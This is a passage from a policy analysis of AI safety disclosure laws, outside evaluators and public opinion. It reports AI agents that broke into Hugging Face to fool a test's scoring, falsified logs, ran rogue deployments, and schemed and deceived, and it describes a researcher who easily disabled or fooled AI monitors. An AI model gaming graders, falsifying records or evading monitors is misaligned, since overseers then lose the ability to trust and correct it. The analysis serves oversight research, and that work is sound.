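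Two of the exemptions appear to contain drafting mistakes. New York exempts internal-use reports made under §1421, but the duty to send them is in §1422. Illinois exempts employee reports made under Section 30, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 does not cover employees. The bill history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the House made no amendments after the Senate passed that text, so the reference to Section 30 is presumably in the signed law. A journalist could argue that these records are open, but a court might well decide that the legislature's intention was obvious, and ordinary exemptions for trade secrets could still apply.

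Outsiders instead get yearly reports with "anonymized and aggregated" information about incidents. California's are due from 1 January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. The laws require officials to send these reports to the governor and legislators. They do not expressly require publication, though reports to a legislature normally become public.

If California's report counted three incidents, one of them during internal use, a legislator would learn that incidents happen, but not which company had them or whether the same fault caused all three. So few companies build frontier models that almost any detail could identify the company involved, which gives officials a reason to leave out even more. California's attorney general and emergency office can pass individual incident reports to the legislature, but must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security first. That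 provision doesn't mention internal-use summaries. New York's office can share the internal-use summaries it receives with other government bodies.

New York's law is also the easiest to expand. Under §1429, its new office in the Department of Financial Services can consider requiring further publication, including of information after an incident, without going back to the legislature.

### What SB 53 has produced so far

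Most of the disclosures the public has seen under SB 53 are frameworks and system cards. Anthropic published a new compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. SB 53 requires large developers to justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, and fines them for breaking those frameworks. A separate voluntary policy may be exempt from both rules. For instance, Anthropic explained in February 2026 why it was dropping its pause commitment, but it isn't clear that the law required this explanation.

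Outsiders have already used the frameworks to check a company's conduct. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied it, and the two sides disagreed about an ambiguous passage on when those safeguards apply. The Midas Project made its case entirely from published documents, by comparing a framework with a system card. It could not have done the same for an incident or an internal model. The first official incident totals are not due until 2027.

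### Europe gives more to the regulator

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

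A signatory must give the AI Office its full framework within five business days of confirming it (Measure 1.4). By the time it releases a model, it must normally also submit a Model Report with its risk assessment, its reasons for going ahead and any reports from outside evaluators (Measures 7.1 to 7.7). The office can demand further documents and run its own evaluations under Articles 91 and 92. None of these American state laws gives officials comparable powers.

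The public receives less. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. Article 78 binds officials to confidentiality. People in the EU therefore can't demand to see a framework as Californians can, though in practice they can read the Californian version online. EU officials see test results that Californian officials don't.

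Europe's definition of an incident is wider as well. The Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's files, even if no one is hurt. Developers have five days to report such a breach, two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death. The Act has no equivalent of the states' annual incident totals and requires no regular report on purely internal models, although developers must notify the Commission once they know a model will pass the computing threshold for systemic risk.

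### Employees and the Federal Trade Commission

All the information described so far comes from the company, which writes the summary and decides whether an event was an incident. Employees are a second source. California's Labor Code §1107.1, which SB 53 added, forbids frontier developers to punish or silence "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

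The protection covers only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another role who finds a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It also covers only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so an employee who gives a document to a newspaper gets no protection from this section of the law. The public may eventually see the effect in the attorney general's annual report, which also has to be anonymous and aggregated.

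Illinois's Section 20 is similar and adds the state emergency agency as a recipient. Illinois also requires an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors. California's SB 53 already requires the same things, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the Illinois channel as going further. As the firm notes, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, which leaves New York employees with the state's general labour law. In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the bloc's whistleblower directive, which can protect people who go public after official channels have failed or when the danger is imminent.

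A third route is the subpoena. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies. It reportedly sought documents about safety incidents and safeguards. The FTC can ask for the internal records behind a public claim, and the states' narrow definition of an incident doesn't limit it. But federal law generally keeps documents subpoenaed by the FTC confidential, so outsiders will probably see only part of their contents, and only if the investigation ends in a complaint or settlement.

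### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary two-page agreement. According to Mascellino, it says companies should have four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three.

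The companies have since agreed to dates, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They will form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. None of these dates is a deadline for the auditors to complete any work.

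In these accounts, the auditors' reports go to the company's own board, and neither the public nor any government body is listed as a recipient. The company may publish a report or show it to an official who asks, but the reported terms require neither. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms similarly.

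This is frustrating because the Accord's auditors are supposed to find out whether a company's controls work, which is more useful than checking whether it has complied with a disclosure law, as Illinois's auditors do. But the public at least gets a redacted copy of what the Illinois auditors find.

### Cost, secrets and overlapping duties

Companies have objected to disclosure laws on all three grounds. Legislators addressed the cost objection mainly through the $500 million revenue threshold. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and letting developers use their existing system cards saves some duplicate work. New York and Illinois do charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and, in New York and Illinois, $3 million for repeat violations.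 Since $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that qualifies as large, a company might still be tempted to hide a bad result if it expected to lose more than $1 million in sales because of it.

Redactions and public-records exemptions give companies substantial protection for their trade secrets. Illinois, where outsiders see the most, also lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to work on the premises. The objection that these laws will still expose trade secrets is weak for frameworks and summaries, which companies write themselves. It is more serious for audits, since an auditor who knows how one company's safeguards work could later work for a competitor.

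The most reasonable complaint about these laws is that they overlap. A developer that learns of an incident must report it to New York and Illinois within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, and may also have to report it to the EU. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Newsom signed SB 53 the next month without that provision. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* records that he called the law a blueprint for other states. New York copied much of it, which has reduced the differences. The three states define an incident identically, so one description of the facts should work for all of them.

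Each state can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, though California and New York can do so only for incident reporting. New York requires copies of the federal reports, but California doesn't, so its officials could have no reports to count in their yearly total. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The terms of the federal testing agreements aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them creates such a conflict.

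Illinois allows a federal standard to replace more of its law, but only if that standard requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent to its own or stricter. The Accord doesn't meet this test while it remains voluntary. Its signatories have accepted that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. If Congress did so and left the auditors reporting only to company boards, Illinois would have to decide whether those audits were substantially equivalent to its own, which the public can read.

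## What outside evaluators are allowed to see and say

Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, no American law requires a developer to open its unreleased models or internal records to an outside evaluator, so an evaluator that wants more access than a customer has needs the developer's permission. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant this access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Most outside assessments rely only on public information and released products.

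### The terms of an invitation

METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, has described the terms it worked under for one review. In October 2025 METR (2025) published a review of experiments that OpenAI had run before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. The experiments tested whether a malicious user could retrain the model to reach dangerous capability levels. METR made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI decided what kinds were in scope. METR had also signed a nondisclosure agreement that required it to send its write-up to OpenAI for review and approval.

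Anthropic gave METR more access the same month, for a review of the company's argument that its models posed no significant risk of acting on their own in ways that lead to catastrophe (METR, 2025). METR read Anthropic's report with and without redactions, asked follow-up questions, and received further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. It could therefore judge whether the redacted passages changed the conclusion, which readers of the public version can't do.

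A report can include everything important even if the developer had the right to approve it. After METR evaluated GPT-5, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed what the public version left out: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato said that none of this affected the conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for that, but a specific list is much more useful to them than a general assurance.

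Findings from Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether models deceive people, often reach the public through developers' system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, included Apollo's advice not to release an early version of the model because it schemed and deceived so much. In early 2026, Apollo had less than two weeks with versions of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The model's outputs often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test, and Apollo gave no formal assessment because it decided it couldn't learn much without long further experiments. Anthropic published that too, but a less candid company could have written only that Apollo had tested the model.

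METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw "chains of thought", the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Each also told METR privately how it uses and monitors AI. No company had the right to approve the final report, although all four received a draft a week before publication.

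The companies could also redact non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. Companies could withdraw without any announcement until they approved the release of their information. If a fifth company had joined and then left after reading METR's private report on it, it would look the same to readers as a company that never took part, much like the silent firms in Dye's model.

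METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected the work. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It still published the unflattering conclusion that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission. Because METR avoided comparisons, a regulator can't tell from the report which company has the weakest controls.

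METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the most unusual access, which went to a METR researcher who spent weeks working inside Anthropic. The researcher acted as a misbehaving AI and tried to beat the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. Disabling or fooling the monitors took only modest effort, which nobody could have learned by sending questions to a model. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

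### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much the auditor must take on trust. At AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1), auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly describe the properties of one system. The researchers call this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.

"Frontier AI Auditing" proposes AI Assurance Level 2 (AAL-2) as the near-term goal for the leading developers. At this level, auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions. They could then comment on whether the company manages its risks well, which a test of one model can't establish.

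The top two levels are not yet feasible. At AAL-3, auditors would check more claims directly, and at AAL-4 they would check enough to rule out significant deception.

Auditors need more access at higher levels. The paper lists model internals, training processes, governance records, interviews with staff and records of how the company allocates computing power. Computing records would matter a lot at the top level, because an auditor who sees only the models a company chooses to show can't tell whether the company has others. A full account of how the company used its chips might reveal them.

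METR's 2026 risk report seems to fall between the first two levels. It covered the companies' internal use of AI, as an AAL-2 audit would, but much of its information about that use came from the companies' own answers.

Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to become more important for four reasons:

- Developers may keep dangerous models for internal use, or give selected customers versions with fewer safeguards. Tests of public products reveal little about either.
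- Criminals and governments already misuse AI, so developers may publish less about risks and safeguards. They already withhold some details of how people might use models to build weapons.
- Future systems may combine several models to solve hard problems, so their final answers will give outsiders less insight into how they work.
- More capable models may deceive testers or deliberately do badly on tests.

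Staff of METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions helped write the paper, and all three organizations could get more work if auditing spreads. That is a reason for caution about how much auditing the paper recommends, but it doesn't weaken these four arguments, which readers can assess for themselves.

### The investigation of the July 2026 incident

The first of those reasons applied within months. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that no customer had used. Eight days after the disclosure, OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigate. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares OpenAI's 37-page report with the outside investigators'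 91-page report, both published on 26 August.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They agreed to answer seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. The first six resemble questions METR had proposed in a blog post the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The question is reasonable, but its answer could shift some of the blame to the outside researchers who wrote the test.

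The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and how the behaviour arose in training. It covered 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI's account begins in May and the agents were still breaking into the company's own systems on 19 July.

Most of the evidence was transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and messages between agents. OpenAI planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice.

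| Visit | Transcripts available by the end | Estimated share of relevant activity covered |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 | About 30% |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Just over 90% |

The investigators started with only about 80 transcripts and got the rest by asking. They also received 1.2 million message entries, but only late on the last day of the first visit. On the second visit they began tracing messages back to the agents that wrote them. In a random sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of those to agents in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and confirmed that most of the activity was missing from the transcripts. It had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, and it used a simpler, broader search for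 the final set.

If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, it would have been based on less than a third of the activity, and nobody outside OpenAI would have known how much was missing. On 3 August, METR had offered to finish with the data it had, as long as it could describe the gaps. OpenAI deserves credit for providing more data, but the agreement does not seem to have required it.

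### What the investigators could not check

The investigators couldn't run the research prototype, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had locked its own researchers out of the model too. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had recommended experiments that remove parts of a model's training data to find out what causes its behaviour. The investigators couldn't do experiments like these on the prototype.

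The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they had to request each set of data and trust the company's description of it. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign of redaction. OpenAI also attested that nothing critical was missing between 26 June and 6 July, a period for which the investigators saw one transcript.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model involved in the incident. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often favoured the agents it was reading about and contained errors that went unnoticed for some time. METR didn't catch the model lying but isn't confident it would have noticed. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive to show auditors. Similar problems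 would be harder to catch in those summaries, because the auditors couldn't check any of the originals, as METR could.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the models' raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how the prototype was trained and used. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone. METR states that, apart from the gaps it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. But METR also writes that it made some editing decisions partly because it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

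### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI saw several drafts of the outside evaluators' report, but the evaluators didn't see OpenAI's own report before it was published. Checking that report wasn't part of their assignment, so readers have to compare the two reports themselves.

The accounts differ on why the models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report says they did it to cheat by finding the test's solutions online. METR concluded that they could already generate the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post from the same day, accepts much of METR's explanation, so the company's own two documents leave different impressions. A developer that believed the first explanation might respond by hiding the answers better, which would not have helped.

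They also differ on whether the agents successfully falsified records. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. METR found 96 successful cases, in about 7% of the transcripts, although all were small experiments and easy to spot. Both can be right if OpenAI's monitors use different records from the ones METR received, but if the records are the same, OpenAI's statement is too reassuring.

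The number of impossible tasks in the test is unclear. METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI reports that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Models may have solved some of the "impossible" tasks in a way the creators didn't intend.

Only OpenAI has explained why nobody stopped the models earlier. An internal team noticed some of the behaviour in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to the agents' message board, and the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. The technical report concludes that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the blog post uses "should have". An outside investigator might have been able to find out which wording is fairer, but the agreement excluded that question.

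Hugging Face provides a third account, and it could examine its own servers without an invitation. Forlini found its report, first published on 29 July, more technical than OpenAI's, with lines of code and evidence from its systems. She also points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt it gave the agents.

Some commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report posted on the forum LessWrong, thought the outside investigation was too limited to deserve its name. They objected to the small team, the narrow questions and the use of an implicated model. One argued that the report should not be called independent at all because OpenAI could redact it. That goes too far, since a report written entirely to suit OpenAI would probably not have contradicted the company on motive or listed its own weaknesses at length. But the critic is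 right that OpenAI could refuse to invite METR next time.

### Testing without an invitation

Anyone can buy access to a released model and test it, but the terms of service may forbid the most useful tests. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use, for example, banned customers from bypassing its safety measures, which researchers have to attempt to find out whether the measures work. A company that objects can close the account without having to sue. Around the end of 2023, the image-generator company Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen, who had published evidence that its product reproduced copyrighted film images. It banned him again when he opened another account.

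Safeguards can also block legitimate work. When METR began analysing the July transcripts, OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks interfered. OpenAI turned them off for METR, which calls this crucial to the investigation. A researcher with the same material but no invitation from OpenAI would probably have been unable to continue.

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for researchers who test models in good faith. Companies would promise not to sue these researchers or suspend their accounts if the researchers followed set rules, such as reporting a flaw to the company before publishing it. Several hundred people signed an open letter in support.

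Criminals might pose as researchers, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet people in advance. This would keep the company being tested from choosing its own critics. Companies could also offer a proper appeal to anyone they suspend. The idea of protecting researchers comes from computer security, where many firms already promise not to sue people who report flaws responsibly.

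Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the law against getting around digital locks. The office refused in October 2024, saying the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms, not from that law. Account bans therefore need a separate solution. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending "targeted safe harbors", which would protect only those who follow established good practice. They want to avoid cases where harm occurs and nobody is liable.

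A safe harbour would let outsiders attack the safeguards of a released product without fear of losing their accounts, but it wouldn't give them access to the most secret models, such as the research prototype behind the July incident.

### Who funds and employs the evaluators

Companies usually pay the accountants who audit them, but METR has accepted no funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. It relies on other donors and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It does accept free use of companies' models, which it valued at about $400,000 for the July investigation alone. METR can't pay salaries with this access, but needed it to analyse so much material so quickly, and a company can withdraw it at any time.

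Relying on donors creates other ties, because the field has few large donors. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical newsletter article, estimates that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, directs 30–40% of tracked funding for AI safety. The article's totals contradict each other, so that share is doubtful, but individual grants show how much one funder can matter. Epoch AI, a research group that has built a benchmark with METR, lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving, dated October 2026, on its *Support us* page. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and is married to its president. The newsletter found no evidence that this has affected any grants.

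SaferAI, which ranked Anthropic first in its framework ratings, has similar connections. According to the newsletter, its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic, and an Anthropic researcher advises it on projects that include the ratings. SaferAI is evidently still willing to criticise Anthropic, since it has downgraded the company three times. The newsletter says METR has moved away from the usual donors, but METR's own list includes recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn also backs.

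METR responds to doubts about its independence partly by saying that people shouldn't mistake it for an auditor. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. It has become more ambitious since then, but it still described its 2026 risk assessment as a pilot that was "not designed to provide robust accountability". It stands by the conclusions of both that assessment and the July investigation.

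Evaluators and developers also hire from the same small pool. Elizabeth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, which she heads, and Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI until 2024. Barnes argues that METR can assess developers' increasingly complex safety arguments only if it employs people who might otherwise work for those developers, so it has to compete with the developers on pay. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move between industry and auditing in either direction. Cooling-off periods would reduce conflicts of interest but make it harder for METR to hire the people who best understand frontier models.

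## How withheld results affect public debate

Withholding safety results could leave citizens knowing less about AI risk and trusting the wrong organizations or nobody at all. Legislators may write laws without the evidence they need, journalists may have to repeat whatever insiders choose to release, and critics may be unable to test claims that a model is dangerous or safe. The evidence is stronger for these three groups, who can name work that secrecy has stopped them from doing. It is much harder to show that ordinary citizens would know more if developers and governments published more, because most people haven't noticed the results that are already public.

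### What citizens know

In a June 2026 Gallup survey of 3,152 American adults, 68% called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% in 2025. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 people in early 2026, and nearly eight in ten had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is more useful because it tested what people know. The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, and gave each person a score out of 16 for their answers about what AI can already do. Most knew that AI can translate and recommend films. Just under half correctly judged its ability to deceive humans, and fewer knew that it can act to avoid being shut down.

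Developers had disclosed these abilities. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 had described the model's scheming and deception that May, and news outlets covered it widely. Most respondents were therefore unaware of the abilities for some reason other than secrecy.

People who scored well were more worried. Among those with at least 12 correct answers, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with seven or fewer. Publishing more results might therefore make the public more cautious. But the high scorers were also older and better educated, and someone who assumes the worst about AI could get the questions on deception and shutdown right without knowing about any tests. People who claimed advanced or expert knowledge held different opinions from the high scorers. Of this group, 46% supported unrestricted development,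 as did 39% of the lowest scorers.

### Whom people trust

Americans tend to trust independent experts more than governments, and governments more than AI companies. For the largest survey on this, the AI company Anthropic (2026) paid YouGov to question nearly 52,000 people, and it published the results even though they are unflattering to AI companies. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a 2025 Gallup survey on who should test AI. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) are newer polls.

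| Survey | Who answered | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, November–December 2025 | Whom they trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | Independent experts 43%, federal government 20%, international bodies 20%, state and local government 19%, AI companies 15% |
| Vigers and Lall | US adults, 2025 | Who should run safety tests before release (several answers allowed) | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
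| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, 18–19 June 2026 | Requiring companies to "publicly disclose the results of safety testing" for their most powerful systems | Support 89%, oppose 11% |
| Verasight | The same adults | Requiring independent review of those systems before deployment | Support 89%, oppose 12% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, September 2026 | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | A lot or some 24%, not so much or none 74% |
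| Quinnipiac University Poll | The same adults | Requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development | Support 86%, oppose 9% |

Opinion in other countries looks similar. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the big AI companies. In 2023 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government unit, commissioned a survey in nine countries on whether independent experts should test powerful AI. Agreement ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in the UK and Singapore. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that more people trust their own country and the EU to regulate AI than trust the United States or China. That is awkward for people outside America, because American companies and agencies hold most of the evidence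 about the leading models.

The experts people trust on AI safety usually have much less evidence than the AI companies, which people distrust. In the Bryson Gillette survey, university researchers were among the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety, along with international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. University researchers mostly have to rely on what the companies publish, so withholding results can hurt even citizens who never read them.

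Only a minority of people fit the claim that the public trusts the wrong parties. The lowest scorers on Bryson Gillette's questions, 15% of adults, trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers. A larger group, one adult in five, said they trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. This answer was most common among people who had never used AI (35%), but 26% of the highest scorers gave it too.

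None of these surveys shows that secrecy causes the distrust. People have other reasons to dislike AI companies, and the most common fear in Anthropic's survey was job loss, at 64%. Trust can also rise without a steady rise in openness. Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* found that 31% of 3,007 adults trusted businesses to use AI responsibly in May 2025, up from 21% in 2023. Over the same two years, the large developers' average disclosure score rose and then fell.

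Ignorance of AI doesn't seem to be the main cause of public distrust of AI companies, because experts are nearly as doubtful about them. In 2024, the Pew Research Center put many of the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. It found that 55% of the experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The experts were far more hopeful about the technology itself, with 56% expecting it to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. MITRE's *Harris AI Poll* also found technology experts more willing than the public to use AI regularly. These findings don't rule out secrecy as a cause of the distrust, since most experts can't see the withheld results either.

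### What the answers on disclosure mean

Verasight found 89% support for publishing test results, but it made saying yes easy by giving respondents no "not sure" option and mentioning no drawbacks. Quinnipiac did mention slower development in its question on safety standards, and support was still 86%. The AI Policy Institute (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters in June to test whether their views changed with the wording, and found that most preferred measures for safe deployment to either a ban or a hands-off approach.

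Neither Verasight nor Quinnipiac mentioned in these questions that a published result could help an attacker. In the Verasight poll, 48% of respondents were very concerned about AI helping to develop biological or chemical weapons. Some of them might want a result on that subject kept secret, even though they supported disclosure in general.

Another Verasight question asked about a real dispute, and most people said they didn't know enough to take a side. The poll took place while the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models was in force. Asked whom they trusted more to determine whether "the model is safe", 30% chose the US government, 14% chose Anthropic and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) emphasizes that Americans trust the government twice as much as Anthropic,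 but that comparison covers only the 44% who picked a side.

The 56% gave a sensible answer, because the government had not published its reasons and even someone who read every article about the dispute couldn't have judged who was right. But many of them had probably not followed the news at all, and the poll doesn't distinguish them from people who had followed it and still couldn't tell.

Independent experts may also become less widely trusted than they are now. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults (2026) found that AI is not a polarized issue, but that supporters of the two parties differ in how much they trust scientists to consider the public's interests. The public is unlikely to trust politicians instead, because Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving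 too fast* (2026).

### When people learn more before they answer

In deliberative studies, people get information and time to think before they give their opinions, so these studies could show how the debate would change if people knew more.

The cheapest way to inform people before asking their opinion is a questionnaire that starts with a briefing. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, told respondents that AI had improved efficiency in many industries and could help to create drugs, detect tumors and reduce traffic deaths. This is common knowledge about AI in general, and an outsider could write it without a developer's test results.

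Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a much larger exercise with Meta in October 2023. Online, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. They read briefing material that outside advisers had reviewed, talked in small groups and questioned experts, and Stanford polled them before and after. By the end, majorities in all four countries accepted chatbots that seem human and chatbots that use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users know about it.

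Belgium organized a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, during its presidency of the EU Council. Sixty randomly selected people met over three weekends, heard from experts and wrote a joint set of messages to European politicians. The joint text doesn't show how much each person's opinion changed. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, covers more countries with its Global Dialogues, in which about 1,000 people at a time answer questions online and vote on each other's statements. Participants have tended to trust chatbots more than the companies that make them.

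None of these exercises centred on test results for frontier models. Stanford's participants discussed how a chatbot should treat its users, which people can judge partly from their own experience. A panel discussing whether a new model is safe enough to release would depend far more on its briefing, whose writer could use only what developers and testers had released. If 60 people discuss a system card that leaves out a bad result, they can't discover the result by talking to each other. They are in the same position as the voters in the jury theorem who all follow one source.

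### Experiments on disclosure

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that uses real AI safety results to test how withholding affects people's judgment. Such an experiment could show one group a developer's full test results and another group only the favourable ones, then compare how safe each group thinks the model is. Verasight's June poll included a randomized test, but it varied who was speaking rather than the evidence people saw. Support for making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund was 64% among respondents told that the sponsor was Senator Bernie Sanders and 69% among those told only that it was "a Senator", a difference small enough to be chance.

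The closest laboratory evidence comes from *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, a 2021 paper by Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing to a second player, who then had to guess it. The first player earned more if the guess was high, and the second earned more if it was accurate. Everyone knew that the first player had a number, so Grossman's argument predicts full disclosure. But players often withheld low numbers, and they earned more by doing so because the guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence. Guessers did better when they got feedback after each round.

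Readers of system cards rarely get this kind of feedback, since they may never learn what a developer left out. They also don't know whether the developer has a result at all, which makes it harder to guess correctly than in the experiment. But specialists who follow AI companies for years may be more suspicious than people playing a short game for small sums.

A study published in 2021 tested how people react when health authorities disclose bad news about a vaccine. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues showed more than 13,000 Danes and Americans different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Openness about the vaccine's negative features made people less willing to take it but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to take it and increased belief in conspiracy theories. If people react similarly to AI, a company that publishes a bad result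 may lose sales and gain trust, and it may well care more about the sales. A government testing institute has no product to sell, so it would mostly gain trust. But health authorities start with more public trust than AI companies do, and people may respond differently to bad news from an organization they already distrust.

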